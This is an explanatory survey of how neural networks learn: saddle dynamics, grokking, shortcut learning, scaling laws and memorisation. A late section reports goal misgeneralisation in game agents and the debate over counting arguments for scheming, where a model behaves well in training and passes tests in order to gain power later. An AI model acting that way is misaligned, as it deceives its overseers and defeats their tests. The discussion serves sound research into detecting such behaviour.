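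This account starts from two facts. First, when a narrow network has reached a minimum of the loss, we can copy one of its units and split the outgoing weight between the two copies. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero, but the loss can usually fall in some new direction, so the minimum becomes a saddle. Second, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrower one for a long time. Training then moves in stages from one of these saddles to the next, adding one or a few effective units each time.

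Learning in stages requires some parts of the weights to grow much faster than others. In linear networks, the strongest remaining component outgrows the rest in every unit at once, which leaves the weights close to low rank. In simplified attention, one whole unit outgrows the others. For example, if two units grow according to dv/dt = v², starting at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

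The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting values closer together, while adding width made little difference to linear networks. Making all components equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but not in attention.

The theory also predicts when stages should not appear. Networks with large random initial weights start too far from any effectively narrow network to learn in stages. Small tanh networks do develop low-rank weights early on, but tanh does not preserve proportions between units, so nothing guides training to the next saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks, although their simulations show similar stages in many deeper ones.

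In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long the first plateau lasts when r layers start with weights of small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary size. Its length grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2 and as ε^(−(r−2)) for r of 3 or more. With ε = 0.01, going from three small layers to four therefore makes the plateau about 100 times longer. They also found that a network with a single output leaves the first saddle with all the target's features growing in fixed proportions, so networks don't always learn one feature at a time.

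In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that the best direction for leaving the first saddle favours low rank in the deeper layers. The guaranteed effect is mild. The largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16.

### Staircases and leaps

Rawal and DeWeese's theory requires the target to correlate with the inputs one at a time, which a product of several random digits does not. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied such targets. Each of the d inputs is +1 or −1, and the target depends on a few of them, but the network does not know which. Compare

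- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, which they call a staircase, and
- z₁z₂z₃z₄.

A target's leap is the largest number of new digits that any one term brings in, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD, seeing a fresh example at every step, needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d if the leap is 1. With d = 100 inputs, that is roughly a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the product, ignoring constants and logarithms.

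The staircase is easier because each term helps the network find the next. The digit z₁ correlates directly with the target, so the hidden units soon depend on it. For a unit that responds mainly when z₁ = 1, the term z₁z₂ looks like z₂ alone, and the network can then detect z₂. A method with a fixed kernel can't build on earlier terms in this way and needs on the order of d⁴ examples or features for either target.

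In one experiment, the terms used 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 digits, and each term contained the previous one. The network learned them in that order, with a plateau before each new term.

The single product has the shorter formula but takes far longer to learn, so formula length and learning time are different measures of simplicity. The general claim is still a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and a restricted class of targets, using a two-layer network whose layers they trained separately.

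### Hidden progress on parities

A parity is a single product of k digits, so it has a leap of k and no intermediate steps. Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks make steady progress on such tasks even during the long period when the loss is flat. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley describe the mechanism as a gap between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026).

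Suppose there are 101 inputs, the label is the product of four of them, and a ReLU unit starts with equal weights on all 101. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient signal is about 0.0004 for each relevant weight and 0.000012 for each irrelevant one, so each step moves the relevant weights about 32 times as far on average. The predictions stay near chance for a long time because a unit that favours the four relevant inputs only slightly is nearly useless. The signal is also tiny compared with the noise from a single example, about 0.7. Averaging that noise down to 0.0004 takes about three million examples, in line with the d³ rule.

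Paren's transformer was probably on such a plateau at 10,000 steps, when it seemed to have learned nothing. It solved its parity task when trained for more steps.

Singh and colleagues found that width can replace some of this data. They measure effective width as the number of independent functions needed to approximate the hidden units' outputs. For an idealised learner with noisy gradients, effective width times the number of examples must be about d^(k−1), so a learner with ten times the effective width needs about a tenth of the examples. About k units are enough to express the parity once the relevant digits are known, but extra width helps training find that function.

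### Simple statistics first

On ordinary data, networks first learn crude summaries of the examples. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how much of a network's information about the labels was shared with a linear classifier. In the first passes through the data, a linear classifier could account for almost all of the network's improvement. Later, the network learned things that a linear classifier could not.

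In 2023, Refinetti and colleagues tested which properties of images matter at each stage of training. They replaced each class in CIFAR-10 with artificial data that had the same mean and covariance but no finer structure. Early in training, networks trained on the artificial data classified real images about as well as networks trained on real images. Later, the networks trained on real images did better, as they began to use finer statistics.

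Belrose and colleagues reversed the test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). They trained networks on real data and tested them on artificial data that matched the real data only in its simple statistics. The networks did well on the artificial data early in training and lost this ability later. When the researchers edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of a second class, networks early in training classified them as the second class. For language models, the simple statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs and longer sequences.

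This order is related to the preference for low frequencies, but it concerns the distribution of the inputs as well as the shape of the learned function. Because of this order, stopping training early changes which evidence a classifier uses as well as its accuracy.

### Grokking

In grokking, performance on held-out data jumps when the training loss is already low. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for small tables of arithmetic. A small transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 fitted that half in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the other half.

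Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a one-layer transformer had learned after grokking addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds by rotating:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by the cosines and sines of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, for a few whole numbers k.
2. It combines these with the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, which give the angle for a + b.
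3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), added up over the chosen values of k. The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo p.

For p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. With p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998, so the network needs several values of k to separate the candidates clearly.

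The circuit formed gradually, even though test accuracy jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the circuit's frequencies kept, and again with those frequencies removed. They found that the circuit grew during the long period of poor test accuracy. Accuracy jumped towards the end of this period, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

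### Why generalisation comes late

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the delay:

| Explanation | What happens during the delay | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | a general solution that needs smaller weights slowly replaces a memorised one | below a certain amount of data, memorisation wins |
| Slow relaxation | weight decay shrinks weights that the training data do not constrain | the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay |
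| Kernel regime to feature learning | the network has fitted the data with its initial features and slowly learns better ones | larger initial weights or outputs lengthen the delay |
| Choice between basins | the weights move from one region of low loss to another with a lower learning coefficient λ | λ falls as test accuracy rises |

Varma and colleagues developed the first explanation in 2023. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, so there should be a critical amount of data above which weight decay favours the rule. They predicted, and then observed, that a network that had already grokked would stop generalising if it continued training on less data than this.

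Slow relaxation can occur without a circuit or even a neural network. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, x₁ = ±2 and x₂ = ±1, and should output 5 or −5 according to the sign of x₁. The training set contains only (2, 1) and (−2, −1). All weights of the form (2 + c, 1 − 2c) fit both examples, but the output for (2, −1) is 3 + 4c, which has the right sign only if c is above −0.75. If c starts at −10 and weight decay removes 0.1% of it per step, accuracy over the four possible inputs stays at 50% for about 2,600 steps and then jumps to 100%. The weights change gradually throughout, and halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

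*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, by Nishiyama and Imaizumi, calculates when a model that also learns features fits its training data and when it generalises. If the initial weights have a large scale α, the network fits the data after a time of order 1/α², as a kernel method would. It generalises only around time 2 log(α)/μ, where μ is the strength of the regularisation. With α = 100 and μ = 0.01, the network fits the data at a time of roughly 0.0001 and generalises at about 920. In this model, the delay can be described both as slow relaxation and as the end of the kernel regime.

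Weight decay and feature learning can each delay generalisation, but neither is necessary for a delay. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a two-layer network trained without weight decay, and attributed it to a late change in the network's features. Miller and colleagues found it in linear regression, where the features are fixed. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for studying grokking in layered linear models, where the layers amplify each other's growth.

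### Testing the choice between basins

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. Their estimate of λ, which used only the training data, rose to a peak and then fell while test accuracy climbed, although training accuracy barely changed. The total curvature of the loss followed λ until the end of the transition and then rose while λ kept falling, so the two measure different things.

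The fall in λ was measured, and the paper's formulas do not predict it. For this network, they give a λ of at most about 27,000 for the memorised solution and about 81,000 for a typical general solution. The two values are not comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen. The second also overestimates λ if the trained network effectively uses fewer units than it has.

Cullen and colleagues state that λ indicates which solution a Bayesian learner prefers, but not when training will reach it. Watanabe's theory predicts a switch in the preferred solution as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the dataset stays fixed throughout training.

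Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the timing by borrowing a hypothesis from chemistry, that the logarithm of the delay depends linearly on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada considered the trend consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit explained little of the variation. In a second test, on a different toy model, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which nobody has a good way to estimate for a network.

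Lakkapragada also mentions a regression task on which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower λ than a small model that generalised. λ may therefore be a poor guide to generalisation when comparing different architectures. Even within one architecture, it is unknown whether a low λ leads to the clock-like circuit. Levine poses this as an open problem and suggests starting with p = 5 and nine hidden units.

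### Does λ rise as the loss steps down?

Another problem on Levine's list is whether λ rises when the loss of a deep linear network falls at each step of the staircase. If it does, training would be trading accuracy against complexity as the free-energy formula describes, which would connect Bayesian selection with gradient descent. Estimates of λ for Elliott and colleagues' maze agents did rise at each transition, but the plateaus lie near saddles, where λ is undefined.

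Levine suggests replacing λ at a saddle with a two-sided version, based on the volume of the band of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Some settings near a saddle have a higher loss than the saddle and others a lower one, and any line from one kind to the other must cross this band. If the loss changes at a rate of at most M, at least 2ε/M of the line's length lies inside the band. The band's volume therefore shrinks no faster than ε does, so the exponent that replaces λ cannot rise above 1 at any saddle.

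A more promising approach is to calculate λ for a narrower network. The saddle at which a two-layer linear network has learned k components is a minimum for a network with only k hidden units. For d inputs and d outputs, λ at that minimum is k(2d − k)/2, which does rise with k. Lakkapragada's estimates for trained networks with d = 100 roughly match this formula. At rank 10, the estimate is about 830 and the formula gives 950.

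This gives a rising staircase, but only by ignoring the directions in which gradient descent leaves each saddle. It also doesn't show that λ influences training. A Bayesian learner and gradient descent can add components in the same order, strongest first, for different reasons. The Bayesian learner does so because the strongest components reduce the loss most, and it adds more as the number of examples grows. With gradient descent, the number of examples is fixed and the strongest components come first because they grow fastest. No theorem yet connects the two processes.

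## Shortcuts and behaviour outside the training distribution

The order in which a network learns patterns matters most when two patterns predict the training labels equally well. Once the network has learned one, little error remains for learning the other. If the first pattern later stops predicting the label, the network fails on inputs that it could have handled using the second. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the network is later used on.

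### Why a test set can miss a shortcut

Suppose again that every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, and that no other photograph shows grass. A grass detector would miss every cow on a beach, but it agrees with a cow detector on every training photograph and every held-out photograph from the same collection. Their test scores are therefore identical, however large the test set is. Even if one photograph in 1,000 breaks the pattern, the grass detector still scores 99.9%, and a test set of 1,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions.

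A network can score well on a test set and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which covers only fresh examples from the same source as the test set. Levine points out that to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, we need to know which algorithm it has learned, and the loss doesn't reveal that. For example, networks trained on the multiplication table of a finite group learn an algorithm whose components vary from one random seed to the next.

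### Texture, shape and slabs

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image networks rely on shape or texture by using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Over many such images, when the network named either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape about 22% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

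They then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The same architecture, trained on these images, relied on shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the data. The original network's score on ordinary test images did not reveal this preference. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 92.9% of those images, but for only 16.4% of the repainted ones.

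Networks may rely on texture because it predicts ImageNet classes better than shape does. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues excluded this kind of explanation in 2020 by using artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on one coordinate separated the two classes. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternated in five slabs, so separating them took four thresholds. The trained networks classified ordinary test data almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple coordinate among the examples, but shuffling all the complex coordinates made no difference.

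They found the same pattern with images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although similar networks can learn to classify the photographs when trained on them alone.

The logistic loss helps explain why the network learns so little of the second feature, because examples with large margins contribute little to the gradient. Once the simple feature has raised an example's margin from 0 to 5, that example's contribution is about 75 times smaller, including its contribution to learning any other feature. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in 2018.

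### The price of a rule in bits

In Shah and colleagues' data the complex features offered no advantage. Often the complex feature is the better predictor, and then the amount of data matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as an attempt to send someone the labels of N inputs in as few bits as possible. The message first describes a rule and then corrects its mistakes:

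total bits = L(rule) + N × (average of −log₂ of the probability that the rule gives the correct label).

In one experiment, the images show coloured handwritten digits, and the task is to decide whether each digit is at least 5. A network can use three rules. The first uses the digit's colour, which is simple but unreliable. The second uses the digit's shape, which is harder to learn. The third uses a watermark in the last column of pixels that shows how colour relates to the label in that image, but this requires memorising every watermark.

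For a worked example, suppose that colour gives the wrong label for 25% of the images, shape for 15%, and watermark plus colour for none. These error rates cost 0.81, 0.61 and 0 bits per label. Suppose also that the rules take 50, 1,000 and 10,000 bits to describe. The total costs are:

| Images | Colour | Digit shape | Watermark and colour | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 861 | 1,610 | 10,000 | colour |
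| 10,000 | 8,163 | 7,098 | 10,000 | digit shape |
| 20,000 | 16,276 | 13,197 | 10,000 | watermark and colour |

The shape rule takes 950 more bits to describe than the colour rule but saves 0.20 bits per label, so its total description becomes shorter at about 4,700 images. The watermark rule gives the shortest total above about 14,800. With fewer than about 265 images, listing the labels at one bit each takes fewer bits than using any rule, which corresponds to memorisation. This is much like the trade-off in singular learning theory, with a fixed number of bits in place of λ log n.

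More data therefore helps at first and then hurts. The colour rule fails if the colours swap and the watermark rule fails when new watermarks appear, but the rule learned from an intermediate amount of data works in both cases.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on small fully connected networks. To estimate the length of each rule, they trained a network on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits it needed for new examples before it had finished learning. They predicted the dataset size at which a network trained on all the features would switch. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976, though the real networks switched gradually.

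By this measure, a rule is simple if such a network learns it from few examples. The account therefore predicts how features compete from how a network learns each one alone, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The tests covered only features that are easy to separate.

It also gives a reason for Shah and colleagues' result. When two rules both predict every label, the longer rule doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to encode the labels, so its total description stays longer however large N becomes. More data of the same kind can't make the longer rule preferable, but examples on which the two rules disagree can.

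### Tasks that suit a weaker simplicity bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where ReLU networks' preference for simple functions does harm. They used an outer training loop to design the activation function, a curve with about 50 adjustable points. In each round, they trained a freshly initialised network with the current curve and adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

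For image classification, learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU arrived at a smooth variant that developers already use. When the same networks had to output the class number as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes, irregular activation functions did clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. On modular addition, a wavy activation function made training converge about ten times as fast and essentially eliminated grokking.

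On a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph images, a ReLU network scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function tuned for photographs made the network rely on them more, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The tuning used validation images in which only the photograph predicted the class, so it required knowing in advance which feature was the right one.

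A weaker simplicity bias doesn't always make a network more robust to distribution shift. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP models and measured simplicity as the ratio of their sensitivity to coarse image detail to their sensitivity to fine detail. In one model, smoother activations raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Models with a stronger bias tended to be more accurate under distribution shift but less resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a particular model. Shah and colleagues had blamed simplicity bias for failures under both conditions. The two results are compatible if a preference for coarse features helps when the shift mostly affects fine ones.

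### Inputs that training never covers

Sometimes a whole region of the input space is missing from the training data. Take the odd-number rule from the three-digit problem, and write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The rule is then the product z₁z₂z₃. If the training set contains only the four inputs whose first digit is 0, z₁ is always +1, so every function of the form

c·z₁z₂z₃ + (1 − c)·z₂z₃

fits perfectly. Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk studied such cases in 2023 and found a preference for the fit of lowest degree, the one that multiplies the fewest digits together. Here that means c = 0, which is wrong on all four unseen inputs. (If the first digit really were irrelevant, the same preference would give the right answer everywhere.) They proved the result for models with random features and for diagonal linear networks. Transformers came close to it in experiments, while some other networks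 kept a small share of the higher-degree term.

Longer sequences are another kind of unseen input. A transformer can fit all additions of up to 20 digits with a rule tied to fixed positions, but such a rule doesn't determine what it does at the 21st digit. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers tend to handle longer inputs if the task can be solved at every length by a short program that uses only operations transformers perform easily. In their experiments, transformers generalised to longer inputs when copying strings without repeated symbols, but not when computing parity or doing ordinary addition. They did generalise on addition when each digit carried a label for its position. Huang and colleagues proved a related result in 2024, but for an idealised learner that picks the least complex transformer that fits, not for gradient descent.

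One would expect the failure on parity from Hahn and Rofin's theorem, since the weights that compute parity become more fragile as the input grows. The failure on addition depended much more on the set-up. McLeish and colleagues encoded each digit's place within its number and reported in 2024 that a transformer trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached as much as 99% accuracy on 100-digit additions. In 2025, Lee, Cai and colleagues extended a model's addition from 10 digits to 100 by repeatedly training it on its own answers to slightly longer problems.

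### Learned goals

An agent that learns from rewards can also pick up a shortcut, and it may then appear to pursue the wrong goal competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to move right earned the same reward as one that learned to seek the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

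They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal did not. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and the training levels had more chests than keys. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels largely removed the problem. These few levels were enough because moving right earned less reward in them than going to the coin. This fix required first noticing that moving right and reaching the coin coincided in the original levels.

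### Does counting goals predict deception?

Adding exceptions works only if the wrong goal produces visibly different behaviour in training. A model that understood its situation might behave well in training as a means of gaining power later, which researchers call scheming. Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting this in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. The counting argument runs as follows:

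1. A model that isn't scheming gets high reward only if it has a fairly specific goal.
2. A very wide range of long-term goals could motivate scheming, and a schemer gets high reward whichever of them it has.
3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training process, so training will probably produce one.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse this strict version, because training might favour non-schemers even if they are fewer. He gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are grounds for giving it substantial probability unless there is some reason why training would avoid them.

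In the simplicity version of the argument, training favours simple goals, and scheming allows it to select the simplest one. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is probably tiny. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty anyway, so making one of them its goal only requires the extra parameters to point to it. Pointing to one of even 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires might outweigh that saving. The argument also seems to imply that an agent trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal, which Carlsmith doubts.

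Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit additions. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and nearly all the functions that fit the training set get only about one unseen problem in 20,000 right. Yet trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting fails because it gives every possibility equal weight without justification, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

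Evan Hubinger, whose version of the argument they had criticised, replied on the Alignment Forum that they had counted the wrong things and should have counted the ways to implement a function. Another commenter there imagined a network with a megabyte of memory. A lookup table that fills half of it leaves 4 million bits free, while a one-kilobyte algorithm leaves 7,992,000, so there are 2^3,992,000 times as many ways to store the algorithm. This is the argument about unused weights from the section on random networks, and it predicts generalisation. It supports counting as a method but doesn't show that schemers would have the most implementations, and Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely.

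Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. This is weak evidence, since a language model often has to change its whole answer when one word of a question changes. They claim more broadly that deep learning favours networks that generalise as people want. A commenter replied that engineers have learned to predict how networks generalise, and that they collect more data when the result is wrong.

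A later review on the page of Belrose and Pope's essay cites the coin experiment. An astronomical number of strange policies also fit the levels with randomly placed coins, but the agent learned the intended one. Steven Byrnes replied that an agent in CoinRun can't scheme. He argued that for a system that can, almost every goal fits the training data, because giving the right answers serves all of them. The disagreement is partly about whether to assume the ability to deceive or to count the resources it requires as evidence against scheming.

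*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. A critic responded that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting. The author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. On this view, counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from the real training process.

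### Evidence that would bear on scheming

The most direct evidence would come from measuring how strongly training favours each kind of solution. Researchers could take two policies that behave identically in training, one of which changes its behaviour when it sees a cue absent from training, and estimate how much of parameter space each occupies. If the cue-dependent policy requires k more bits of the weights to be fixed, random sampling would favour the other policy by about 2^k to 1. Nobody has measured k for a realistic model, and gradient descent can depart from these odds, as the experiments on random fitting showed.

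In the forum discussion, Carlsmith objected that Belrose and Pope had not surveyed all the main arguments for expecting scheming. Some of the other arguments depend on the path of training, with a model acquiring a goal early and only later understanding its training well enough to protect that goal. Tests on checkpoints saved during training could show whether the goal or the understanding comes first.

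Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence against scheming, since a schemer that recognises a test would pass it, much as the grass detector passes when tested on images of meadows. Looking inside the network might help, but Levine cautions that a direction in a network's activations can predict a feature without affecting the behaviour. To show that the network uses the direction, researchers have to replace the activations' component along it with the value from a different input and check whether the behaviour changes.

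## Learning curves, memorisation and forgetting

More data can change which rule a network learns, as with the coloured digits, but usually it just lowers the error at a slow and fairly regular rate. A learning curve plots the test error or loss against the number of training examples, n. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Over a wide middle range, the curves followed a power law:

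error ≈ E + A n^(−α)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent α ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the task. Better architectures lowered A but didn't seem to change α.

### What the exponent means

For language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in 2020 that α is about 0.095, treating E as zero. With that value, ten times as much data reduces the loss by about 20%, and halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data.

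Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller formula in 2022, for a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94 nats per token. Ten times as much data nearly halves the last term, but the total only falls to 1.86.

These constants are uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted data recovered from the same work and got a constant term of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data under the original fit, but less than 7 times as much under the new one.

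### Why a power law?

One explanation treats learning as filling in the gaps between examples. With n examples in a space of d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the error grows as the fourth power of that distance, it falls as n^(−α) with α = 4/d, so data with 40 effective dimensions would give α = 0.1. Sharma and Kaplan proposed an account of this kind in 2020.

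Another explanation assumes that there are many separate facts or skills to learn, with a long tail of rare ones. The k-th most common one matters in a share of examples proportional to k^(−(1+a)).

1. After n examples, the network has met the items down to a rank of about n^(1/(1+a)).
2. The rarer items, which it has not met, matter in about n^(−a/(1+a)) of new examples.
3. If the network gets those wrong, α is a/(1 + a). With a = 0.1 this is 0.09, close to the 2020 estimate.

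In the long-tail account, a network can learn each item abruptly while the average loss across all items falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues found some support for this in 2023. As language models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly, though on others it declined gradually. The two explanations can both be partly right, and a good fit to a power law doesn't distinguish between them.

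### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed this loss as a shared measure of progress. Writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the factor ranges from roughly four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

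*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.91 nats per token for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore rose from about 40% to 47%.

A scaling law with fixed constants predicts a slowdown. If developers multiply data and model size by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a steady percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. Either the inputs grew much faster in 2026, or the constants changed because OpenAI changed how it trains.

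The published chart can't show which, because its horizontal axis is dates rather than training compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) asked for the same plot against compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. This fits with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, so the size of the jump may be partly specific to OpenAI.

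Whatever the cause, forecasts based on the old constants were inaccurate for 2026. A scaling law describes one combination of architecture, data and optimiser, so a developer who changes the combination moves to a different curve. The new curve may still follow a power law, but with different constants.

Loss also leaves out much of what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not reflect this later training.

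### When data run short

Scaling laws usually assume fresh data. If compute keeps growing and the supply of text doesn't, developers have to repeat examples. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 language models to measure the cost of this in 2023. They estimated that U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth about as much as

U × (1 + 15.4(1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

fresh tokens:

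| Passes through the data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 40 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth, in multiples of U | 1 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 16.4 |

Four passes over a dataset are therefore nearly as good as one pass over four times as much data, but 40 passes are worth little more than 15 times as much. The formula is too optimistic because it leaves out the harm repetition can do. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a dataset 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of the training data, and kept the rest unique. An 800-million-weight model trained this way was only as good as a model half its size.

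The value of repeated data also depends on the training recipe. In 2025, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied training with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual strength. They estimated that combining strong weight decay with larger models, and averaging the predictions of several such models, could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data.

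### Clean patterns before noisy labels

Networks can fit entirely random labels, but Arpit and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks learn real data differently. The team trained networks from 100 different initialisations for one pass through the data and recorded how often each example was classified correctly. Some real images were consistently easy and others consistently hard, while examples with random labels differed much less in difficulty. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on clean test data peaked early and then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

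The gradient explains most of this order. Suppose a training set has 100 similar pictures of cats, ten of them labelled "dog". At first, the network responds to all 100 in nearly the same way, so 90 examples push its output towards "cat" and ten push it towards "dog". The network can fit the ten only by using details that set each one apart, and few examples push it to learn any one of those details. Stopping training early therefore helps keep the network from fitting wrong labels, but it can also keep it from learning rare examples that are correct.

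### Why memorising rare cases can be necessary

Feldman argued in 2020 that a learner has to memorise training examples that are the only ones of their type to get close to the lowest possible error. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 training examples are each the only example of a rare type, such as an unusual breed of dog, and each of these types makes up on average 1 in 20,000 of all cases. Getting one type wrong adds an average of only 0.005 percentage points to the learner's error, but getting all 1,500 wrong adds 1,500/20,000, or 7.5 percentage points.

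The learner cannot determine whether a lone unusual example is mislabelled or is the only sample of a real type. If four out of five such labels are correct, fitting them all is still better than ignoring them all, so learning the rare types also means memorising the mistakes.

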